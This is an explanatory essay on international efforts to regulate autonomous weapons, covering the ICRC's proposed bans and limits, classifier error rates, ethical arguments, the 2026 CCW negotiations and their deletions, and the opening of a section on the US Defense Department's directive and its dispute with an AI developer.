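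Existing law arguably already covers much of this proposal. Humanitarian law forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likens the use of a weapon that its user cannot understand to "blind firing". But states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law, and a treaty could settle that disagreement.

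The ban's scope depends on what counts as predictable. Nobody who launches an autonomous weapon knows exactly what it will hit or when, so the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". A weapon that kept learning after launch would probably not meet this standard, because by the time it attacked, its software would differ from the version engineers had tested.

Software that stops learning before launch is harder to classify. Its developers can measure how often it errs over thousands of test images but may be unable to explain why it picked out any one of them. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. If courts read "unpredictable" strictly, the ban would cover nearly every drone that recognises targets by camera, including one that attacks only tanks. If they read it loosely, a good test record might be enough, even though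 developers could not tell from it which van the software would mistake for a troop carrier. One expert told Defense One in 2021 that the debate would turn to the meaning of such words.

The ban also shows that predictable scope, the basis of Aguirre's case for lenience toward narrow AI, is not enough. A drone that can attack only vehicles has a predictable scope, but it could still be illegal under the ICRC's test if nobody can predict which vehicles it will identify as military.

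### Weapons that target people

The anti-personnel ban, modelled on the mine ban, would prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any weapon with a target profile that represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank's engine.

The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" against people, whereas the Ottawa Convention defines a mine only by its design. An army that used a missile-defence gun against people approaching its base would break the ICRC's rule even though the manufacturer had built the gun to hit missiles.

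The ban would leave a lot of killing legal. It would not cover a drone that searches for tanks, even though the drone will kill their crews, because the tank triggers the attack. A pilot could still chase a single soldier across a field by remote control, because a person chose the target. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, supports the ban but warned in *Targeting people* (2019) that it would not be enough by itself.

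### What the limits do

The limits on other weapons follow from how the ICRC applies the law to the user who activates a weapon. It treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation, because nobody makes a decision after that. Before activating the weapon, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon runs. This is possible only if the range of events that could occur is small.

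The limit on targets would confine these weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, radars, warships and tanks. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location or how an army uses them or intends to use them. A hotel is a lawful target while troops sleep in it, as is a bus while it carries soldiers to the front. If the soldiers get off after the launch, the user's judgement about the bus is out of date. A tank's military nature doesn't change this way. Tanks and submarines are also easier for a sensor to recognise than a lorry that an army has borrowed from a farmer. The limit would rule out many targets that armies want to attack, because military supplies often move in ordinary vans and pickups.

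The limits on duration and area reduce the chance that the weapon encounters something unexpected. Suppose civilian lorries use a road at random, one every two hours on average. If a drone watches the road for ten minutes, the chance that a lorry appears is about 8%. If it watches for a whole day, a lorry is practically certain to appear.

The limit on scale restricts how many attacks a weapon can make, and so how much damage one mistaken assumption can do. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty similarly exempts some weapons that hold fewer than ten small explosives, if each seeks out a single object. But a cap on each weapon does little about attack drones, which usually strike once and are destroyed. An army can launch a thousand of them, so the cap would have to apply to the whole operation.

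The limit on situations is meant to keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example by using it far from shipping lanes or inside a fenced compound. In its 2024 draft, the ICRC wrote of avoiding "concentrations" of civilians, which might allow a drone to operate over farmland with a few tractors in it. Its later position paper would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which would rule out most inhabited land.

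The remaining limit requires that a person be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself, and the 2024 draft also requires a backup, as amended Protocol II does for scattered mines. A drone without a radio could therefore be legal if it had a timer. The exception allows for jamming, but weapons that nobody can call back then have to meet only a rule about when they stop. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the power to intervene too, but it did little to help them.

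The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse an army from taking precautions. If a slower weapon would let a person stop a bad strike and is practical in the circumstances, the army may have to use it.

### Narrowness as a duty on the user

Neither ban mentions generality or intelligence. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by the part people play in selecting and attacking targets, and says that the weapon need not contain AI. Mines count under its definition.

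Aguirre treats narrowness as a property of a system, which a developer can demonstrate once and then rely on. Under the ICRC's proposal, the user has to maintain narrowness by choosing a place, a period and a kind of target that keep the possible outcomes few. The same tank-hunting drone could be legal over an empty desert and illegal over a suburb. The manufacturer could not get the drone certified as legal in advance, because it does not decide where the drone flies.

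A narrow design still helps a weapon avoid a ban. It is easier to predict what will trigger a weapon that responds to one radar frequency than one that uses a general-purpose model to interpret a whole scene, so generality could get a weapon banned indirectly. High intelligence would not exempt a weapon from the anti-personnel ban, however accurately it classified targets.

### When half the targets are civilians

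A classifier is software that sorts things into categories, here fighters and civilians. Suppose one correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, and a drone carries it over a town where 1 person in 20 is a fighter. Among 2,000 people, 100 are fighters and 1,900 are civilians. The classifier selects 95 of the fighters and 5% of the civilians, which is also 95 people, so half of those it selects are civilians.

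The classifier's error rate is low, but it applies to a very large number of civilians. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population and *e* is the error rate for both groups, the share of civilians among those selected is

(1 − *p*)*e* / [(1 − *p*)*e* + *p*(1 − *e*)]

The result is one half whenever the share of fighters equals the error rate. The table shows how it changes with the population.

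| Fighters in the population | Civilians among those selected, 95% accuracy | Civilians among those selected, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 in 5 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 91% |

An army could test the drone near a front line where half the people are fighters, find that 5% of its selections are civilians, and then send it unchanged to a town where 84% of its selections would be civilians. In a town where 1 person in 20 is a fighter, lowering the civilian share of selections to 5% would take a classifier that selected 95% of the fighters but only 1 in 380 civilians.

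Overall accuracy can be an even worse guide. In that same town, a program that never selected anybody would classify 95% of the people correctly, the same share as the classifier that picks out 95 civilians.

The drone could be required to select a person twice before attacking. If the errors in the two selections were independent, the share of civilians among the people it attacks would fall from 50% to 5%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle on the first pass will probably still be holding it on the second. Checking with a different kind of sensor would help more than taking a second photograph.

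The limit on situations matters because the proportion of civilians present affects how many the weapon selects. In a trench where 99 people in 100 are fighters, the 95% classifier would select about one civilian for every 1,900 fighters. Using the weapon in the trench instead of the town can therefore protect civilians more than raising the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 99%.

### What the classifier does not measure

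Even in the trench, some fighters may be protected because they are surrendering, unconscious or badly hurt, and a fighter's status can change within seconds. A classifier that labels all of them "fighter" would be 100% accurate, but a weapon that used those labels to choose targets would still carry out unlawful attacks.

The ICRC doubts that a target profile can capture these differences. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one who is about to shoulder it. A white flag means surrender to some states but only a request to talk to others. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a base, which would look the same on camera whatever the motive. A thief who means to sell the weapons for personal gain remains protected,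 but soldiers may shoot one who is taking them to help the enemy.

Humanitarian law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An officer who knows that half of the people a drone selects are civilians has reason to doubt every selection. A correctly identified fighter may also be standing beside a school, and the classifier was not built to assess whether an attack there would be proportionate.

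This is strong evidence against using such drones in towns, but it does not prove that every use would be unlawful. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. A possible exception is an attack on a remote trench during an assault, with a cut-off after two minutes. Supporters of a ban without exceptions therefore need either an ethical argument or a reason to think that armies would not limit themselves to such cases.

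### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that the first question was whether it is wrong in itself to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the particular case, much as a verdict is worthless if no judge has weighed the evidence. The ICRC adds that a soldier can decide not to fire even when firing would be lawful, and that removing the soldier removes this possibility of mercy.

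The usual reply is that people killed in war have seldom received this kind of consideration. A gunner who shells a wood at night knows nothing about the people in it. A soldier killed by a frightened teenager does not obviously die with more dignity than one killed by a machine, and most people would presumably accept some loss of dignity for a better chance of survival.

Asaro's argument is strongest against weapons that select individual people as targets. The gunner chooses a place, whereas a person-seeking drone scans individuals and kills those who match a pattern, which comes closer to passing sentence on them. Better sensors do not weaken the argument. Human Rights Watch maintains that even weapons that adequately protected human life could not respect human dignity.

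But the dignity argument does not fit the proposed ban very well. The crew of a tank destroyed by an autonomous weapon also die without anyone having considered them, and the ban would allow that. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and calls them "most acute" where people are the target. That is a reason to draw the line at weapons that target people, though someone who took dignity seriously enough would also ban drones that hunt tanks.

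Public opinion gives the argument some legal weight. Since 1899, treaties on war have included the Martens clause, under which the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific rule does. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which opponents' most common reason for rejecting autonomous weapons was that machines should not be allowed to kill. Such surveys show that the intuition is common, but respondents rarely have to weigh it against fewer deaths.

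### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, described the responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could not control what the system learned. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose those victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed and that armies therefore should not use such weapons.

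Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that engineered products fail at some rate even when everybody has done their job, so regulators set a tolerable rate. They argue that the moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design with that in mind. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, add in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that states can be held accountable for what their weapons do, as well as individuals through criminal trials.

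The ICRC's own reading of the law also closes much of the gap. Under that reading, commanders must foresee every strike before they activate a weapon, so a commander who activates one without being able to do this has already done something wrong. The gap remains only when everyone took proper care and the weapon failed anyway, a problem armies already face with faulty shells.

In practice the gap may be wider. Prosecutors usually have to show that the accused intended a war crime or knew what would happen, and a commander could point to the manufacturer's good test results. If nobody can reconstruct why the software attacked, the prosecution may fail. But this problem is just as bad when a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, so it supports the ban on unpredictable weapons better than it supports a special rule about targeting people.

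### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the best-known case that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he observes that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, which robots do not feel. A robot also does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against encoded legal rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban could lead to deaths that such machines might have prevented. They also doubt that a ban would work, because automation advances in small steps and no single step is clearly the one to forbid.

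The ICRC replies that this is the wrong comparison, because people will use the weapons either way. The choice is between people who pick their targets and people who let a machine pick them. In its view, any difficulty people have in foreseeing the effects of their attacks gets worse when they do not know the target.

That is a good answer when a pilot could fly the same drone, but a weaker one when jamming makes piloting impossible and the army would otherwise shell the whole village. The ICRC's point about precautions could then count against its ban, because an army must choose whichever practical weapon harms civilians least, and that might one day be an autonomous one.

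Arkin's governor has a more immediate problem. A rule against shooting people who surrender is easy to program, but the governor can apply it only if something else has recognised the surrender. How readily the robot fires also depends on its owner. A designer can make a classifier more cautious, so that it spares more civilians and misses more fighters, but an army that is losing will be tempted to make it less cautious.

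Simpson and Müller's test of fairness would at least allow a comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. Roughly, an army could use the weapons if they put civilians at no more risk than the soldiers they replaced did. Applying the test would require honest records of who died in attacks by the weapons and in attacks by soldiers, which armies have little reason to publish.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also warns that anti-personnel weapons could spread beyond the armies that might meet Arkin's standard to police forces, which are allowed to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and terrorists. Such groups might ignore a ban, but they would find it harder to get finished weapons if no state made them.

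Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the legal standard, so he and the ICRC hold similar views on present drones. They disagree about whether the law should permit better ones in future. The ICRC wants to rule that out early, as states did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. In its position papers, the ICRC wrote that armies use autonomous weapons against objects and not people, apart from mines. If Russia's V2U attacks when it detects human activity, as Ukrainian specialists suspect, that is no longer true.

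## The text agreed in the UN weapons talks, and what was cut from it

In September 2026 the expert group under the CCW agreed on "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The elements follow the two-tier approach but omit the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross had asked for. In the final week negotiators cut the clause closest to the other ban the Red Cross had asked for, on weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

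The elements are not binding, but they matter because the CCW parties have since agreed to keep working on an instrument, and because Russia and the United States accepted them even though both oppose a treaty.

The adopted report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 in the list kept by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. It is easily confused with GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 that contains several clauses states later removed. The December wording below comes from the draft itself. The description of the adopted version is based on a published quotation of the definition, delegates' statements in the meeting room and two accounts of the changes, not on the full official text. One account is from Human Rights Watch (2026). The other, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), is a South Korean news magazine article that compares the adopted report with the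 chair's draft of June 2026.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and components that are "functionally integrated" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Ban on use | Kept in substance |
| Weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Removed |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
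| The human part | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Target types, duration and area | States should limit them | Probably kept in some form |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Removed |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Nothing significant without a person | Accounts conflict |
| Switching off or self-destruction | States should ensure it | Probably kept in some form |
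| Legal review of modified weapons | States should carry it out | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned, but in the draft by June 2026 | Removed |

The entries marked "probably kept" are clauses that neither account lists among the removals.

### Which weapons the definition covers

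The December draft applied the usual definition of an autonomous weapon to "functionally integrated" combinations of weapons and technology. Aurel Sari quotes the adopted definition, from paragraph 25 of the report, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That definition keeps identification as a separate function, as India, Japan and Singapore had wanted in 2025, and adds that the system must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

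The addition pleases the few states that insisted on the word "lethal", but it excludes few systems. Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that could kill someone counts even when an army uses it against an unattended radar. A system that can only jam radios would presumably not count.

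In den Bosch added that the definition does not depend on a system's primary function or what it was designed for, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals of that kind. The Phalanx gun therefore appears to count, because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, although navies bought it to stop missiles. The Ottawa Convention, by contrast, bans a mine only if it was designed to be set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. A test of capability is harder to evade, because an army cannot exempt a drone that can strike without its operators' approval by promising that they will always give it. It is less clear whether a drone that would first need a software update is already "capable".

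The paragraph's definition also covers a weapon for which a person has chosen only a class of targets, such as tanks, because the weapon still selects which tanks to attack. In den Bosch distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets", such as one particular formation, which the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. His explanation seems to imply that a weapon confined to such a group is not autonomous under the text.

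This could be a large gap. Suppose an officer spots a column of thirty lorries and sends ten drones, which divide the lorries among themselves. The drones might fall outside the definition, even though no person chose which ten lorries they hit. The column can also change after the launch, for example if an ambulance joins it.

Sari is more concerned about networks of weapons and sensors. Under the older wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The phrase "operating together" could cover much looser combinations, in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and the nearest drone attacks. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this and points out that states might now have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a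 weapon.

When an army links many narrow systems, the looser wording has an advantage over Aguirre's tiers, which do not settle whether regulators should assess the whole network or each drone in it. But the network's parts can change from one strike to the next, so a reviewer could not list them all in advance.

### What the prohibitions add to existing law

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. All these rules already applied to armies, whatever weapon they used. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war, and states that never joined it accept their core as customary law.

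Neither version bans any type of weapon by name, whereas earlier CCW protocols ban blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. An inspector can tell by examining a laser whether its maker built it to blind people, but cannot tell by examining a drone that it is incapable of lawful use, because that depends on every use an army might make of it.

The word "incapable" also means that a single lawful use is enough to keep a weapon out of the prohibited tier. A drone that finds and attacks people might be lawful against a remote trench for two minutes during an assault. If so, the prohibition would not apply to the drone, and an army that sent it over a town would instead be breaking the ordinary rules on attacks. The prohibited tier may therefore contain almost no weapon that an army would want to buy.

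The clause that negotiators removed would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". Because this test depended on the circumstances, the same drone could have passed it over the trench and failed it over the town.

한겨레21 reports the 2 September debate on this clause. Israel wanted to keep "limited" and drop "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to use the available information to assess expected harm, but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects before using it, because unexpected things happen in battle all the time. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing duties.

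The American objection that the clause merely repeated the law is hard to reconcile with the Israeli objection that it added a condition. Israel seems to have read the clause more carefully. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, but it does not mention anticipating those effects, so Israel's version would have repeated the treaty almost exactly.

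Austria still had a good argument, because the rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm they expect, and a commander who has no idea what a drone will hit cannot form an honest expectation. On that view, the duty exists with or without the clause, so deleting it changes little. But a defence lawyer might point out that states considered such a clause and removed it.

### Limits on the weapons that remain legal

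For all other autonomous weapons, the December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under a distinction Pakistan proposed in 2025, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack, or by setting limits before it begins. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a good deal of control, but too little information to exercise much judgement.

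In the final week, states argued over whether to change the wording to "control and human judgment", as the United States and others preferred. Portugal and Pakistan were among those defending the old order, arguing that "control" without "human" before it might mean control by the machine itself. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If that clarification stands, the change is mostly symbolic. Neither version specifies how much control is enough.

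The December draft lists measures for achieving it. For example, it says a commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks should limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the drone can make by itself. The drone's software should not be able to change the mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the flight to attack lorries too. People should be able to deactivate the drone in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a timer that disables the drone would satisfy this last measure, as it could under the Red Cross proposal.

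The draft would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects". Read literally, this rules out people as targets and comes close to the ban proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States probably did not mean that, because the ICRC was still asking them to add the ban eight months later.

The text is not binding, and most of these measures are worded as recommendations, beginning with "should". The draft also recommends training operators and taking steps against automation bias. These would have been useful to the Patriot crews, although a government could formally comply by adding a single lecture to a course.

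The limit on the number of engagements was cut from the text. Navies have a reasonable objection to such a limit, since a gun that had to stop after five missiles would leave the ship undefended against a sixth. But a state could have set the number high.

The evidence conflicts on whether the adopted text restricts self-modification. 한겨레21 lists the clause against changing mission parameters without human approval among those cut. But hours before the adoption, Turkey was still explaining that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised. States may have removed the paragraph that evening or replaced the June wording with a weaker version.

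### How the last week went

In den Bosch opened the final session on 31 August with a draft he had circulated in July. On 3 September he circulated a revision without the paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records him telling delegates that some of them would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language. Replacing it with "should" would have risked weakening duties that states already had, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

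Most of the delegations that spoke next were ready to accept the revision. South Korea's delegate said, "we are actually there." Switzerland called it a minimum basis for going further and warned that more deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". Armenia welcomed the fact that safeguards on reliability and bias were still in the text.

Reliability was no longer in the report when the group adopted it, so states must have removed it in the last day and a half. The most detailed account of those hours is a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays it for Xinhua, China's state news agency. On the last day the group met in closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. American and Russian diplomats pushed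 through extensive changes. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up.

According to that investigation, the two countries had several safeguards removed: the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, the reference to ethics, and the requirement that people review AI-selected military targets before a strike. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, describes the human review as a key safeguard.

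It is unclear what that review would have involved. Requiring a person to check every target before every strike would have amounted to a general ban, because the weapon would no longer be autonomous under the text's own definition. The review more probably concerned the assessment commanders make beforehand. The nearest clause in the December draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

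Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia as examples of the states that weakened the text, but they were not responsible for every cut. Other governments objected in open session, and the chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture on behalf of delegations he did not name.

The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, having stopped the clock so that the adoption would still count as Friday's business. Switzerland and Brazil accepted a text with more deletions than they had said they could tolerate. Their position was weak because refusing would have lost them three years of work, while governments content to have no text could keep asking for cuts until the last hour. Austria told the preparatory meeting a few days later that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

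### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

These four requirements were added after the December draft, though news reports of their removal might suggest they were older. That draft required only that the people responsible for a weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, and that operators understand its capabilities. By June 2026 the chair's draft had a clause that would require states to be able to predict, trust, trace and explain how a weapon works.

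Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham gave definitions drawn from AI and robotics. Traceability means recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability means reliably anticipating these under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability means understanding them.

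Turkey raised a more difficult objection, that nobody can realistically demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Someone still has to decide how much predictability is enough, and neither the definitions nor the deleted clause did so. The ICRC's "reasonable degree of certainty" leaves that decision to judges.

Traceability avoids this problem, because a weapon either keeps a record or does not. Italy defended it as a safeguard against unintended attacks. It would be most useful after an attack, when investigators have to tell a software fault from a reckless order. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that deleting traceability had weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong. Armies have a practical objection, since a drone that explodes on impact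 destroys its records unless it transmits them first.

According to the chair's summary, the adopted text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This provision covers some of what predictability and explainability would have required, but gives an outside reviewer less to test.

### What the other deletions mean

Removing design and development makes the text apply even less directly to engineers. The December draft stated that humanitarian law applies to developing autonomous weapons as well as to using them, and that designers must take the prohibitions and limits into account. Many of a weapon's faults arise at that stage, when a company chooses the training images and decides how certain the software must be before it attacks, neither of which the commander who launches the drone can change.

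*Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study from a Dutch security institute (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), found that the framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. It recommends continuous legal review of systems that undergo material changes. Under a similar provision in the December draft, states would have reviewed any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Without that provision, a government could review a drone model once and then let the manufacturer send new recognition software to ten thousand drones without another review, although existing law may still require one.

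Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. Human rights law, which restricts killing much more tightly, governs most police work and border control. The practical loss may be modest, because the CCW applies to armed conflict anyway. In den Bosch's summary still links human control to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than humanitarian law.

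States' reasons for cutting the reference to ethics are harder to find. The December draft referred only to "due regard for ethical considerations", which a commander could satisfy in almost any way. A government worried about legal precedent might still want to avoid a duty that no court has defined.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, held about every five years, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what to do next. The conference was due to meet from 16 to 20 November. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

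Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The total of thirty days was five more than the seven countries had asked for, and negotiators would have a year longer to use them.

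The conference cut both the negotiations and the protocol from the text because Russia refused the word "negotiate", but it kept the 2028 deadline. The final all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The expert group will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It will also recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) by 日本時事新聞.

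The type of document a mandate calls for matters more than the verb used. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a treaty in 2024. The CCW's mandate calls only for an instrument, which could turn out to be a set of voluntary guidelines.

The expert group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it from recommending a binding text, and Austria can block it from recommending a voluntary one. The parties have therefore postponed their main disagreement to 2028 while keeping the consensus rule that prevented them from settling it in 2026. The CCW has not restricted a weapon since it revised its mine rules in 1996.

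### How many states want a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, 66 of them CCW parties. By the end of the September session the count was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55%). Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign wants a treaty, and its counts measure slightly different positions, but support clearly rose.

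Votes in the General Assembly produce larger majorities, because a state can support a resolution without wanting a treaty. The December 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with Russia and the United States among those against, and 7 states abstained. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a new resolution in committee on 29 October 2026. The full Assembly usually votes in December.

The 163 votes therefore show that very few governments are willing to vote against international action on these weapons, not that 163 would join a ban. The opponents include Russia, the United States and Israel, and a treaty without them would leave out several of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. It might still influence them, as the mine ban influenced major powers that did not join it.

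### What the governments want

Austria has made the fullest case for a treaty. At the September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it argued that people must always remain in control of these weapons, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also said that more discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements, since they had just lasted through the expert group's final week. The dispute over "anticipated" supports the argument about interpretation, because Israel, the United States and Austria each described the existing law differently.

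Russia repeated at the same meeting that existing law is enough, and said that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war, much as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also opposes moving the talks out of the present forum, where it has a veto. The possible advantages deserve consideration, but they would be harder to verify without the traceability that Russia objects to.

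The United States also opposes binding rules and prefers voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Governments can revise guidelines as the technology changes, and armies that would never sign a treaty may adopt them. But the elements agreed in September were also voluntary, and the United States still insisted on weakening them.

China's position is less clear. It welcomed the September report, told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies, and called for a mandate that every party could accept. These statements are compatible with a treaty, but they don't commit China to anything that Russia or the United States might refuse. China had also insisted on keeping the word "lethal".

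Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, accepted the elements on conditions that leave them very little force. In a statement before the adoption, it said that every "must" in the text applies to a state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so some of these sentences may require nothing of it. It also said that "control and human judgment" creates no new standard and does not require constant direct control, and that the elements should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

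Those conditions help explain how states that disagreed so widely could adopt the same text. Austria took it as a basis for negotiating a treaty, while Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it would never become a treaty.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" debate in which only a treaty counts as success. It argues that this hides points on which states already agree, and that in present conditions "something might be better than nothing". The September text gives this argument some support, because governments could use the agreed definition, carry out legal reviews and train operators now, whatever happens in 2028.

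The deletions are evidence against this view, because every clause governments removed was voluntary. Governments that dislike only binding rules would have had little reason to object to traceability in a non-binding text. But they may have expected the text to become the first draft of a treaty, as Austria hoped and Turkey feared. In that case, guidelines that could never become a treaty might have kept more safeguards, but Austria and its allies would have had to give up seeking a treaty.

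## The US directive on autonomous weapons, and a developer's refusal

The US Defense Department has had written rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, before states began discussing them in Geneva. Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023, allows the armed forces to build and use these weapons on certain conditions, and senior officials must approve some kinds in advance. In effect, the directive permits narrow autonomy, although it has no criterion for how narrow a system must be. In early 2026 the department fell out with the AI company Anthropic over whether a developer may forbid the use of its general-purpose model in a weapon, which the directive does not address.

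### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used "human operator". Removing "human" does not change the meaning, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

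An operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous. A person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but it fires without asking.

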